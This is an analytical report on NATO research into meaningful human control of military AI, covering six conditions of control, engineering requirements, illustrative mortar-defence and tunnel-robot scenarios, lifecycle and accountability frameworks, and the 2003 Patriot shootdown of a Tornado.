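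The executive summary contrasts "perceived problems", such as the fear of "killer robots", with the real challenges of speed and complexity. This contrast is doubtful because speed is one of the main reasons people worry about autonomous weapons. The task group also took lethal robots seriously enough to include in its report a scenario with an armed ground robot in tunnels.

The summary is more useful on what control would involve in "cognitive warfare", which aims to influence how people think and decide. It calls for a proactive approach in a field where the effects of influence operations matter more than whether the information is true. It also says that access to data, especially from social media platforms, should be a security priority because countries need it to discover influence operations. One of the symposium's papers, *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare* (Kosack and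 Krüger, 2025), considers how people and AI could work together to strengthen resilience against such operations.

Control is harder to define here than with a missile, because an officer who approves a message written by a generative model has a great deal of control over the message but very little over its effects. The officer can read every word and, unlike the supervisor of a Phalanx, has plenty of time. But nobody can predict who will pass the message on, how others will alter it, or what readers will believe a month later, and nobody can recall it.

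According to the summary, it is difficult in operations across several domains to choose the best available effect and to give different commands a common picture of the situation. Control then depends on several headquarters whose information may not match. The participants discussed repeatedly testing AI systems in the settings where forces will use them, and bringing users, engineers and scientists together from the start.

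The symposium also called for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control. Researchers therefore still lacked a dependable way to measure it five years after the exploratory team. The summary warns that technology is changing faster than people and institutions can adapt, and urges the panel to prevent human factors from becoming "the first victim of speed (again)". That would be difficult without a measure, because a programme manager can easily show that a system has become two seconds faster but has no comparable figure for how much control its operators have lost.

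## The task group's six conditions for control

Measuring how much control an operator has lost requires first establishing what control consists of. The exploratory team proposed six conditions for control, and the task group later added a working description of control and some example requirements for engineers. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Dstl researchers Michael Boardman (a member of the group) and David McNeish, explains all three.

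### The working description

According to the task group, human control means that people can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems" in order to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't, now or later.

"Informed" excludes Article 36's example of a person who presses a button without understanding the situation. "In sufficient time" excludes an officer who understands the situation fully but gives an order that arrives after the gun has fired. "Influence" doesn't require a decision about every action, because a person can influence a system by restricting its area the day before as well as by stopping it. The description also refers to an ability, so an officer who watches a gun all night and never intervenes is in control, provided that intervening would have worked.

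The part about effects combines two aims that Boardman and Butcher had kept separate in an earlier paper from the exploratory team. They distinguished *effective* human control, which helps a system perform well, from *meaningful* human control, which keeps its use ethical and lawful. In describing control, they mentioned only "the best possible operational outcomes". The task group's version adds the prevention of unwanted effects, including future ones. For example, a program that sends supply trucks along the safest road every morning may work well today, but an enemy may notice the pattern within a week.

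The description doesn't mention weapons, so it covers the supply trucks as well as a missile. It also doesn't mention law or morality, or specify who decides which effects are desirable. A commander who wants to shell a village and has a weapon that reliably does so is in control of it under this description. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted much the same conclusion about their ruthless commander, but they also required someone to understand that others may hold them to account, a requirement missing from the group's description.

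*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) proposes an alternative list of five elements: awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon and its settings to a target), control of the context, predictability, and accountability. The first four overlap with the task group's six conditions, but the group does not include accountability. One defence of this omission is Horowitz and Scharre's view that accountability follows when somebody makes an informed, conscious decision.

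The military setting may also explain the omission. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2024) observe that armed forces always assume human control and tie it closely to responsibility, which they express through ranks and orders. Researchers who work with armed forces might therefore see no need to mention it. Van Diggelen and colleagues contrast this with the moral and legal purposes others have in mind, such as human dignity and democratic consent, which they agree are important. But a government cannot show that a weapon is lawful or acceptable by showing that it fits the working description.

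### Six conditions that come in degrees

Boardman and McNeish call the six conditions "dimensions" because a person can have more or less of each, and how much they have changes during use. An invented example without weapons shows how the conditions differ. A logistics officer uses a program to choose routes for 30 supply trucks.

*Freedom of choice* is the degree to which a person can choose among all the possible courses of action. If the program displays three of the 20 usable roads, the officer has some choice, but the program has already ruled out the other 17. Freedom can also shrink when one option takes more effort than another. If accepting the program's plan takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a busy officer will usually accept it.

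*Ability to influence the system* depends on the functions that designers provide. The officer may be able to mark a bridge as closed before the trucks leave, or recall them afterwards. Either counts, because the condition includes limits set in advance as well as live intervention. The condition fails if the trucks are out of radio range, even if the recall button works. An officer who can reject a plan but cannot change how the program weighs speed against safety has only a little influence.

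The *time* condition requires enough time to absorb the information, decide, and change what the system does. An officer who needs six minutes for one convoy and has ten will run short if a second convoy needs a plan in the same ten minutes. The condition can also fail after the decision, if the order reaches the drivers after they have passed the turning.

*Understanding of the situation* means having an accurate enough picture of the surroundings to make an informed choice. Yesterday's flood map might be accurate enough for planning a trip on a hill road but useless for one along a river. Extra information sometimes reduces understanding, as when 30 moving symbols on a screen make it hard to notice the one truck that has stopped.

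*Understanding of the system* includes knowing what state it is in, where its information comes from, how good that information is, and why it recommends one thing over another. The officer may know every road in the province without realising that the program ranks them by fuel use rather than danger. How well people can understand a program depends partly on its type. A planning algorithm can list the figures it added up for each road, whereas a deep-learning model may not provide a reason that the officer could check.

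*Ability to predict* means knowing how the system would behave in other circumstances, and how its surroundings would affect it. The officer may understand why the program chose today's road but not know whether it would stop the trucks or send them through a city if that road closed. Boardman and McNeish include the information environment in these surroundings, as well as the physical one. For example, an enemy could steer the convoy by posting false reports of traffic jams. Predictions are usually least reliable in circumstances that nobody has tested.

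The conditions affect one another. More information may improve the officer's understanding, but reading it takes time. Strength in one condition cannot always make up for weakness in another. An officer with no means of influencing the trucks would not control them, even if the other five conditions were fully met. Boardman and McNeish describe nominal control as a lack of time, understanding *or* ability to affect the system, so a serious failure in any one of these is enough to make control an illusion.

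### Turning a condition into a requirement

In engineering, a requirement is a statement of what a product must do, or of a limit it must stay within, for the customer to accept it. Boardman and McNeish add that a requirement must be unambiguous and either testable or measurable. Designers use requirements to decide how to build a system, testers use them to decide whether it works, and the different specialists on a project use them as a common reference.

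The task group drafted nine example requirements based on the six conditions. All of them use "shall", a word that some delegations in Geneva had refused. In a contract, "shall" marks an obligation, so the buyer can reject a product that doesn't meet the requirement.

| Condition | What the system shall provide | Quantity for the project to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Enough choice for people to affect its behaviour | How much choice |
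| Ability to influence | Functions for affecting its behaviour, and a way to limit its effects, such as by time, area or permitted action | How much functionality |
| Time | Time to understand the situation and the system, predict its behaviour, decide, and act | How long |
| Understanding of the situation | Information about the present, and about the likely future in which the system will act unsupervised | How accurate an understanding of each |
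| Understanding of the system | Information about the state it is in | How accurate an understanding |
| Ability to predict | Information for predicting its behaviour in the circumstances, and suitable environments for training | How accurate a prediction |

Seven of the nine contain a phrase in square brackets, such as "[sufficient time]", which each project must replace with something measurable. Of the two without brackets, one concerns the ability to limit the system's effects and the other concerns the training environments. Testers could start on the first immediately by setting a boundary and checking that the system stays inside it.

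For the supply trucks, a completed requirement might be that the program shall give a trained officer at least six minutes between displaying a plan and sending the trucks. A programmer can build that delay, and a tester can check it with a stopwatch. If the company delivers a program that sends the trucks after four minutes, it has not met the contract.

These are only examples of the types of requirement a project might use. Until someone fills in the brackets, they don't meet Boardman and McNeish's own definition of a requirement, because "sufficient" is neither unambiguous nor measurable. Some of the wording also needs work, because the requirements for freedom of choice and for functionality are identical except for the words in brackets. A project could easily meet both with the same button and overlook that they were meant to test different things.

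Most of the examples also refer to an "appropriately trained" person. Using a weapon safely does take training, but the phrase doesn't define how much, so if officers fail a test, the manufacturer can blame their training while the armed forces blame the screen. Before the test, a project should therefore specify the training, including how many hours it takes.

### Testing with real users

An acceptance test determines whether the customer takes delivery. Boardman and McNeish expect many of these requirements to need tests with users, in live or simulated conditions, that measure how well both the people and the system perform.

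For the supply trucks, testers could recruit 20 logistics officers from the units that will use the program and give them the specified training. Engineers who helped build the program would be poor substitutes because they know where it goes wrong. Each officer would plan several simulated convoys, some at night and some near the end of a long shift. In three runs, the testers would plant an error, such as a recommended road that crosses a destroyed bridge.

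The stopwatch measures how long the officers take, and the planted errors show whether they understand the situation well enough to object. To test their understanding of the system, the testers can pause a run and ask them what the program is doing and where its information came from. To test their ability to predict, the testers describe a change, such as a flooded road, ask them what the program will do, and then run it to check their answer.

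These trials produce numbers, but the numbers need careful reading. With three errors for each of 20 officers, there are 60 chances to catch one. Suppose they catch all 60. When there are no failures, statisticians often estimate the highest plausible failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, as three divided by the number of trials:

3 / 60 = 0.05

So the officers might still miss one error in 20 in the long run. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which isn't quite true when each officer accounts for three of them. Showing a miss rate below one in 100 would take about 300 trials without a miss.

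A system that fails the test may still be usable if the designers improve the display, or if the armed forces add a second officer or use the program only for convoys that give at least an hour's notice. The requirement forces someone to choose among these options before the system goes into service.

### A base under mortar fire

The six-minute requirement is easy to meet because trucks can wait. The Berlin workshop's rapid-defence scenario is harder because it involves automatically protecting a site from incoming fire. Boardman and McNeish mention that point defence, the protection of a single place or ship, may require faster responses than a live supervisor can manage.

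In this version of the scenario, with a storyline and numbers invented for illustration, a base lies beside a town. A radar detects incoming mortar shells, software calculates where each will land, and a gun can destroy them in the air. A duty officer at a console must approve each use of the gun.

One evening the radar picks up an object. The officer has to decide whether it is a shell and whether it threatens anyone, since a shell heading for an empty field needs no response. The officer also has to consider whom the gun might hurt. A helicopter could be in the line of fire, and the gun's rounds could land on the town.

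The shell takes 20 seconds to arrive. The gun must start firing at least five seconds before impact, which gives the following budget.

| Step | What happens | Time needed | Seconds since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting, by machine | The radar finds the shell and the software calculates its path | 4 s | 0 to 4 |
| Detecting, by the officer | The officer notices the alarm and finds the shell on the screen | 2 s | 4 to 6 |
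| Understanding | The officer checks what the object is, where it will land and what else is in the air | 5 s | 6 to 11 |
| Deciding | The officer chooses whether to fire | 3 s | 11 to 14 |
| Acting | The officer presses the button | 1 s | 14 to 15 |
| Intercepting | The gun fires until it destroys the shell | 5 s | 15 to 20 |

The officer needs all 11 of the available seconds, so anyone who looks away for a moment or asks the control tower about a helicopter will be too late.

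An automatic mode, in which the gun fires unless the officer stops it, would make the officer's task harder. If the gun can reach the shell by second 12 and fires at once, the officer has eight seconds to object but needs 11. If the officer is late, the gun fires even if the object is a helicopter, whereas a late approval would leave the base undefended. A government might still prefer the automatic mode because shells are more common than mistakes, but it should not count the veto as much of a safeguard.

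### When the attack changes

If a rocket arrives in ten seconds, the radar and software still need four seconds and the gun needs five, which leaves the officer one. The officer could press a button within a second of an alarm, but would be reacting to the alarm without having understood anything.

With a salvo of six shells, two seconds apart, the officer has 21 seconds to deal with all six, because the radar has the first shell's path at second 4 and the gun must begin firing at the sixth by second 25. Six separate decisions would take 66 seconds. The officer could instead approve one response to the entire attack, but would finish studying the screen at second 11, when it showed only four of the six shells, so the approval would also cover two objects the officer had not checked.

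A slow drone leaves the officer much more time than a shell does. If the radar detects the drone four kilometres away, it flies at 40 metres per second, and the gun must fire before it comes within one kilometre, the officer has 75 seconds. The difficulty is identifying it. An incoming shell is almost certainly hostile, but a drone may belong to the enemy, another unit on the base, or a journalist. The time condition is therefore largely met, and the officer is more likely to fall short on understanding the situation.

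The last variation begins after the shell has exploded. The shell's path shows roughly where it came from, and the software could propose firing back. If the mortar crew needs four minutes to pack up and leave, the officer has up to that long to decide, about 20 times as long as for the interception. But return fire would hit people and whatever is around them, while the gun only had to hit a shell. The crew may have set up in a schoolyard, which the radar data alone would not reveal. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defence against objects might cover the gun but would not cover the return fire. Even if an armed force automates the interception, speed is no reason to automate the return fire in the same way.

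### What the commander can settle beforehand

If the duty officer can't control the gun in 11 seconds, the base commander may still be able to control much of what it does by making decisions before an attack. The comparison below is for a salvo of shells.

| Condition | During the attack | Before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The officer can fire or hold fire | The commander can choose between modes, or leave the gun off and rely on shelters |
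| Ability to influence | A stop button, if the officer reaches it in time | Sectors where the gun may not fire, and types of object that it must ignore |
| Time | Fails after the first shell | Hours or days |
| Understanding of the situation | Incomplete, because new shells keep appearing | A forecast of who will be in the air and on the ground |
| Understanding of the system | No time to ask why the software labels an object a shell | Training and technical briefings |
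| Ability to predict | Depends on what the officer already knows | Trials with recorded attacks, friendly aircraft and false alarms |

During the attack, the officer most clearly lacks time, and so can't make much use of the other conditions. Before the attack, the commander can meet five of the six conditions reasonably well. The exception is understanding of the situation, because the attack has not happened yet. The task group's example requirement for the likely future situation applies here. The commander needs good reason to believe that no helicopter will be in the line of fire when a shell comes, but doesn't need to know when that will be.

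Closing the airspace around the base would make that forecast more reliable. It would not help if an air ambulance might arrive without warning. The commander would then have to forbid firing along its approach route or accept that the gun might hit it. This arrangement works only if the limits stay accurate, so someone must be able to change them.

The duty officer has little control over the response to each incoming shell but a good deal over the conditions in which the gun operates. If a helicopter reports that it will land in ten minutes, for example, the officer can understand the message, block a sector and confirm that the gun has accepted the change. A design team that measured only the response to incoming shells would miss this control, and might conclude either that the officer is unnecessary or that a bigger approval button would solve the problem.

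Keeping the approval button for salvos could be worse than removing it. If the gun hits a helicopter, investigators will find that an officer approved the shot. Boardman and McNeish mention Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for a system they had little or no control over. The commander who allowed firing in that sector had days to decide and probably deserves more of the scrutiny.

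### Who decides what is sufficient

The base's designers still have to replace "[sufficient time]" with a number. They could run trials, find that trained officers need 11 seconds, and write that into the requirement. The system would then meet the requirement against a single shell but not against the rocket. The project would have to buy a radar that detects launches earlier, or stop relying on live approval against rockets and justify the gun by its limits instead.

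They could also base the requirement on the machine. The rocket leaves one second, so they would require one second, and the system would pass. A tester could check either number with a stopwatch, but the form of the requirement doesn't show which one amounts to meaningful control.

The main weakness of the approach is that it leaves open how much control is enough. Article 36 added "meaningful" to "human control" to raise that question, and the example requirements leave the answer as a placeholder in square brackets. Often a project team with a deadline and a budget will have to fill it in, and they may be tempted to describe whatever the system already does as sufficient.

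Boardman and McNeish reply that no single approach to human involvement suits every use of AI in defence. The right combination of controls depends on the purpose, the surroundings, the threats, the time pressure, the risks of the system's behaviour and the regulations that apply. They also acknowledge that specific methods need much more work.

They are right that one number could not serve both the trucks and the gun, since six minutes is far too long for a mortar shell and 11 seconds is too short for a convoy. The brackets also have one advantage over an undefined adjective, because somebody has to write down a figure that a reviewer can challenge or an inquiry can find after an accident.

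Although uses vary, a defence ministry could still set a minimum for each one. It could require every project to derive "sufficient time" from trials with trained people, and forbid deriving it from the time the machine leaves over. The figure would still differ between a convoy and a gun. Without such a rule, a project could argue that a faster threat makes less time sufficient, because time pressure is one of the factors that determine how much control is appropriate. The officer's one second would then meet the time condition.

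## Control before, during and after an operation

In the mortar example, the base commander could block a sector of sky hours beforehand and so had more control over the gun than the duty officer, who had seconds to act. The task group extends this idea to a system's whole life. People affect a system's behaviour when they write the law, design the software, test it, train its users and plan a mission, and they can correct the system afterwards.

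### When nobody can watch

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, give four reasons why live supervision may not work, including that an enemy or bad weather can cut the communications link and that events can move faster than a person can respond.

An operator may also have too many systems to watch. If one operator looks after 30 drones and needs 20 seconds to check the video from each, a full round takes ten minutes, so a drone could follow the wrong car for almost that long before the operator noticed. A second operator would halve the delay.

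The fourth problem is complexity, which more staff would not help with. If a program combines thousands of readings to rank one target, an operator with hours to check the ranking may still be unable to tell whether it makes sense. Boardman and McNeish cite a review by Tsamados and Taddeo, who find that most writing on the control of AI in use assumes a supervising operator. Tsamados and Taddeo consider this inadequate, especially for foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks).

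Boardman and McNeish say that control people exercise beforehand or indirectly may be the only feasible kind in such cases, but that does not make it sufficient.

### Three questions about control

The task group's final report, published by NATO STO, classifies control by when people exercise it, who exercises it, and what they act on.

People can exercise control in real time or beforehand. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference in terms of control engineering. Six of its ten authors belonged to the task group. Real-time control relies on feedback, as when a driver sees where the car is going and corrects the steering. Prior control is mostly "feedforward", which means that a person acts on a forecast and can't correct the result. The paper's oldest example of a tool that can get out of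 control is a throwing spear from Schöningen in Germany, about 300,000 years old. The thrower controls it until it leaves the hand and can't correct a mistake after that.

One person may have control, or several may share it. In some battle tanks, the commander searches for the next target through a separate sight while the gunner concentrates on hitting the target the commander has selected. People of very different ranks can also share control. Flemisch and colleagues mention the White House Situation Room, which can have a live connection to a raid such as the one on Osama bin Laden, so that the president can abort it.

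Control can also be direct or indirect. A soldier who orders a robot to stop controls it directly, while a soldier who locks the door of the room it was about to enter controls it indirectly. Flemisch and colleagues use "indirect control" as another name for prior control, but the task group's report treats directness and timing as separate questions. This is more useful because control during a mission can be indirect, as when the soldier locks the door, and control before a mission can be direct, as when an engineer programs a boundary into the robot the day before.

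### A robot in a tunnel

One of the task group's scenarios involves an armed ground robot in tunnels, where radio works badly. In an illustrative version, the tunnel is 600 metres long and the link reaches only the first 100 metres. The robot moves at half a metre per second, so it takes almost 17 minutes to cover the remaining 500 metres and the same time to return. For more than half an hour, nobody can monitor it or tell it to stop.

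The commander therefore has to set limits before the robot leaves. According to Boardman and McNeish, a chain of command can restrict a system's time, area and behaviour, program its responses to particular situations, and specify when it must shut down or abort. In this case, the robot must not pass the end of the mapped tunnel and must be back in radio range within 40 minutes. It may fire at remote-controlled guns fixed to the walls but never at people.

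Kate Devitt, an Australian member of the task group, has proposed "advance control directives" for situations like this one. The name resembles the "advance care directive" in medicine, a document in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander's directive for the tunnel might include the following instructions.

| Situation | Instruction | Weak point |
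|---|---|---|
| A person is ahead | Stop, back away and hold fire | The robot may not recognise someone lying under a blanket |
| A mounted gun opens fire | Fire back if there is no person within ten metres of it | Someone may be sitting behind a thin wall |
| The robot loses track of its position | Halt and lock the weapon | The enemy may capture the robot |
| The link returns | Report and wait for orders | An enemy may be imitating the link |

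Boardman and McNeish say that prior control is meaningful only if it accounts for possible moral, ethical and legal contingencies. This is hard because nobody can think of them all. Suppose a wounded man is lying across the tunnel and the roof has fallen in behind the robot. The robot can't follow its directive to back away, and the directive doesn't cover whether it may drive over him.

A general rule to stop whenever no instruction applies would cover this case. It works for a slow robot on the ground, but a drone that stops its engine falls on whatever is below, and a gun that stops during a mortar attack leaves the base undefended.

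The medical comparison also has a limit. When a patient's directive does not fit the circumstances, doctors and relatives at the bedside can work out what the patient would have wanted. In the tunnel, the software applies the directive as written, and the commander cannot withdraw it until the robot comes back into range.

The commander's forecast becomes less reliable the longer the robot is away. Flemisch and colleagues compare this with a chaotic pendulum, which obeys simple mechanical laws but soon becomes practically impossible to predict. The comparison is loose, since a robot that stops in uncertain situations is much more predictable than such a pendulum. They expect that, with enough time and complexity, most people would stop calling prior control either effective or meaningful, but they don't specify how long is too long. They mention combining Horowitz and Scharre's informed,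 conscious decision with a restricted area as one way to deal with the problem, but doubt that this would satisfy a law that required control to be meaningful as well as effective.

The commander may do better to reduce the time the robot is out of contact. If the robot drops a small radio relay every 100 metres, an operator can watch it all the way, and the directive is needed only if a relay fails. The directive still has to be good, because the enemy may destroy the relays.

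### From the law to the debriefing

The task group divides a system's life into six stages, which Boardman and McNeish describe. Each stage affects what the commander at the tunnel entrance can do.

Control starts with politicians, officials and military leaders. Their laws, policies and doctrine, and the culture of their organisations, influence all the later stages. In a NATO country, defence AI policy follows from national AI policy, and NATO policy and (for some systems) humanitarian law also apply. These rules can change after engineers have finished building a system. If a government decides that robots may fire underground only with live human approval, the army has to modify a robot built to work without a communications link, or deploy it unarmed. Boardman and McNeish therefore recommend regular reviews of how new rules affect human control.

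*Design and development* may have the greatest effect on control. Engineers break each job into steps and assign each step to the machine or a person. Boardman and McNeish want them to treat the loss of appropriate human involvement as a risk in itself, and to check for it by reviewing that division of work and the results of user trials. Design mistakes are hard to fix later. If the robot relies on satellite navigation, which doesn't work underground, it probably can't follow an order to return within 40 minutes.

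The philosopher Steven Umbrello, whom Boardman and McNeish cite, considers control through design more stringent than control during use, because it does not assume that an operator's ability to intervene is enough. The operator may not understand why the system behaves as it does. This is a good argument for careful design, but the designers have not seen the specific place, such as a particular tunnel, where the system will be used.

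*Testing* usually establishes whether a system meets its requirements and complies with the law. Boardman and McNeish also want testers to formally assess whether the human role is right for every intended use and environment. But the test may be too easy. A robot that recognises people standing in a dry, well-lit passage may miss people crouching in dusty air.

*Training, rehearsal and mission planning* come next. The armed forces train and test operators and commanders, and planners adapt the limits to the threat, the place and the law that applies there. The commander writes the directive at this stage and needs to know what the designers and testers found out, but may not receive that information. If the unit has rehearsed only with a working link, the commander has never seen how the robot behaves without one.

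During *mission execution*, people can intervene if they have a link to the system. Otherwise they rely on the limits. They can also change how much the system does on its own, for instance by taking over the weapon while leaving the driving to the robot. The danger is that something changes after the robot has left. A friendly unit might enter the tunnel from the far end because nobody told it about the robot, and the commander could not contact either.

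The *debriefing* is meant to establish whether the system worked as intended and whether people used it as intended. It matters most after a system enters service, after engineers retrain its software, and when forces take it somewhere new. Operators also need a way to report misuse or a loss of control.

A mission without casualties can still contain a serious error. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, which people can often judge only in hindsight: a correct action, an incorrect action, a correct decision not to act, and an incorrect decision not to act. Suppose that the robot fires at nobody and returns on time, but during the mission it mistook a crouching man for a mounted gun and held fire only because its weapon had jammed. The error is recorded in the robot's log, but if the unit reviewed only the shots fired in its debriefing, it would miss the error and send the robot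 out again.

The stages do not always follow in this order. After reading the log, engineers might retrain the recognition software overnight. The robot may then recognise crouching men but behave differently in other ways, so the earlier tests and the commander's training no longer fully apply. If a full test takes two weeks and the next mission is tomorrow, the unit can keep the old software, postpone the mission, or run a short test and set tighter limits. Boardman and McNeish describe such rapid reassessment in the field as necessary but challenging, and leave the method to future work.

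### Two systems that nobody controls together

The Berlin workshop's surveillance scenario can illustrate a different problem, which arises when separately controlled systems interact. In an illustrative version, two units watch the same border district. The first flies drones whose software reports vehicles that behave unusually. The second runs a program that collects such reports, gives each vehicle one point per report, and flags any vehicle with points for another look. Both units have trained operators, tested software and a stop button.

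A farmer stops his truck beside a bridge to check a loose wheel. A drone reports the stop, the program adds a point to the truck's suspicion score, and a second drone comes to look. The drones make the farmer nervous and he drives off fast, which the program also flags as unusual. More reports bring more drones, and he leaves the road to hide under some trees. By then the truck has six points. An officer takes the six reports for six independent reasons to suspect the driver, but they all result from the loose wheel and the surveillance itself.

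The drone operator could have recalled the drones, and the program's operator could have deleted the points. Each controlled one system, but neither could see that the two systems were driving each other. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can keep control of each system but lose control of the combination. Testing each system alone would not have revealed the problem, so Boardman and McNeish want armed forces to reassess systems when connecting them and to monitor the result for unplanned behaviour. Neither system can fire, but the officer may report the truck to people who can.

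Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when share prices crashed suddenly. Flemisch and colleagues attribute the crash partly to a large number of trading programs worldwide. The programs acted too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to manage. Regulators later added rules, including automatic pauses in trading when a share price moves too far. The pauses are a form of prior control, and they work because the regulators have authority over the whole market.

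Perhaps nobody in the border district has that authority. The engineer Mark Maier, whom Flemisch and colleagues cite, lists independent operation and independent management among the typical features of a "system of systems". The two units would need a joint commander with the power to disconnect the systems, and a display that shows where each report came from.

### Seventeen methods and a bow tie

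The task group identified 17 potential methods for keeping control. Nordic Defence Sector names three kinds: design guidelines, metrics for situation awareness (how well people understand what is going on around them), and organisational training. They apply at different stages. A guideline might call for designers to show the origin of every report, a metric could measure during an exercise whether officers noticed it, and training could teach officers not to count the same observation twice.

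The group hopes the methods will lead to further research, so they are best seen as candidates. Including a method on the list does not show that it keeps people in control, or how much control it adds.

The group uses a "holistic bowtie model" to relate the methods to one another. According to GovConExec, the model connects human-machine systems, organisations and societies with larger systems such as Earth and space. Flemisch and colleagues explain it in detail in their chapter.

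The name comes from a diagram that safety engineers use, notably in the chemical industry. They put a dangerous event, such as a leak from a tank, in the centre, its possible causes on the left, and its possible consequences and ways to limit the damage on the right. The lines converge on the event and then spread out, forming a bow tie. Flemisch and colleagues instead put a critical situation in the centre, one that may still turn out well or badly, so that designers can use the diagram before anything has gone wrong.

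They put the person and the machine in the centre and add increasingly large layers around them: the system of systems, the organisation, society, the Earth and finally space. Every layer has physical, cognitive, ethical and legal aspects.

For the tunnel robot, the central situation could be its encounter with the wounded man. The commander's directive is just left of the centre, and the unit's training, the ministry's purchase of the robot and the law that permitted it are further left. The robot's report is on the right, followed by an investigation, then perhaps a court case and a change in the law. A design team could use the drawing to notice that the investigators depend on a log that the robot does not keep, and add one before delivery.

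Users of the model can enlarge the part that interests them but should not delete the rest. Flemisch and colleagues call it a rough mind map of causal relationships rather than a precise timeline. It can help a team find a missing connection, but not calculate how much control anyone has.

The outermost layer, outer space, is harder to justify. Flemisch and colleagues suggest including a system's surroundings only up to the scale beyond which analysts expect no substantial effects. By that standard, most analysts would omit outer space from a drawing about a tunnel. Flemisch and colleagues would still include it, partly because the sun affects the Earth and people have always explored new places.

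They also require control to be more than effective: it must make sense to the people it affects, at every level from the local user to society. They would not call a drug dealer's control over an attack dog meaningful, even if it were excellent. But they agree with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that a system can be under some people's meaningful control and still behave in a way others find unacceptable, so it is always necessary to specify whose control is meant.

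### The sunrise diagram and the oversight grid

In 2020, Britain gave the Group of Governmental Experts another diagram of the lifecycle, which people who work with it call the "sunrise" diagram. Boardman and McNeish describe three layers. The inner layer shows six stages of a weapon's life, the middle layer gives examples of activities at each stage, and the outer layer shows wider influences such as regulations and standards. The diagram is meant to show that many people contribute to control, at different times and with different amounts of influence.

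Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum arrange much the same material in a grid of three periods and three kinds of control. They developed the grid for autonomous weapons, but Boardman and McNeish think it applies to other military AI and call it perhaps the most comprehensive framework in the research literature. The examples here are selected from theirs.

| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
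|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Humanitarian law, legal review | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of whether the policy worked |
| People and procedures | Training, division of tasks between people and machines | Monitoring of compliance, records of who is responsible | Analysis of incidents, reports of misuse |
| Engineering | Requirements, tests, review of training data | Limits for the mission, rapid tests after retraining | Use of mission data to improve the software |

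The grid is better than the sunrise diagram for finding gaps. A manufacturer that has tested its robot thoroughly but made no plans for incident reports would see an empty box. The bow tie is more useful for examining a particular decision, because it starts from one situation and traces what led to it.

All three can make control look better than it is. An army can fill all nine boxes of the grid with poor training, hasty tests and legal advice that nobody follows. The sunrise diagram also suits the British position that people should be involved throughout a weapon's life. The number of people in the diagram may impress readers who don't ask what any of them could do about a particular strike. In the tunnel, none of the people involved can stop the robot, though dozens may have contributed to its behaviour.

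### Who answers for a death in the tunnel

Suppose the robot kills a civilian who was crouching in the dark. The officials followed the law, the designers met the contract, the testers ran the agreed tests, and the commander used a machine that had passed them. Each could reasonably say that someone else made the decisive mistake. If many people share control, perhaps nobody has enough of it to be answerable. Tracing would also fail, because it requires at least one person to understand the system and accept responsibility for it.

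Defenders of shared control reply that an organisation can assign responsibilities at each stage and record them. Boardman and McNeish call for clear lines of accountability and list the "apportionment and recording" of responsibility among their examples of oversight. They also quote the British defence ministry's policy that human responsibility must rest on "a clear and consistent articulation" of how people exercise control and what its limits are.

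For the tunnel robot, the head of testing might sign a statement that it recognised a standing adult in 97 of 100 trials and that nobody had tested it with people crouching. The training officer would confirm that the commander had read this. The commander would then record why the mission was acceptable anyway, for instance because a patrol had just searched the tunnel. If the civilian dies, investigators can check whether the statement was true, whether it reached the commander, and whether the patrol had searched the tunnel. They are much more likely to find out who was at fault than if they had only a certificate that the robot had passed.

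This reply works only if the records begin before deployment, when the testers' omission happened. Boardman and McNeish place the recording of responsibility in the "during deployment" column of the grid. Someone also has to sign as the person responsible for the connections between systems, or again no one would be responsible for the farmer's truck.

A signature does not prove that the signer had any control. The commander may have had two minutes to read 80 pages, or may have been ordered to send the robot in regardless. Flemisch and colleagues argue that only people with enough ability, autonomy and authority to control a situation should be accountable for it. A useful record would therefore also state how much time each person had and whether they could refuse. Without that information, the last person to sign could take the blame, becoming the "moral crumple zone" that Boardman and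 McNeish warn about.

Even good records may not lead to a conviction. As Amoroso and Tamburrini pointed out, a war crime requires intent or knowledge, and several people who were each slightly careless may have had neither. The records could still support disciplinary action, compensation for the family and improvements to the robot.

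## Evidence on whether supervisors control automated weapons

Signatures and training records establish who was supposed to control a weapon, but not whether the supervising crew actually controls it. Some of the best evidence on that question comes from the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew.

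The Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (2017) is by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is more likely. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

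### What the crew saw

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

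The crew had about a minute to decide, more than five times as long as the duty officer needed in the mortar example, but they had very little to base a decision on. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's IFF equipment had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit, so the airmen didn't know that IFF could not identify them. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

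The missing reply must have seemed to confirm that the target was a hostile missile. But the computer had already counted it as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's check largely repeated the machine's own test. To check independently, the crew would have needed a wider picture of the airspace, which they didn't have. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

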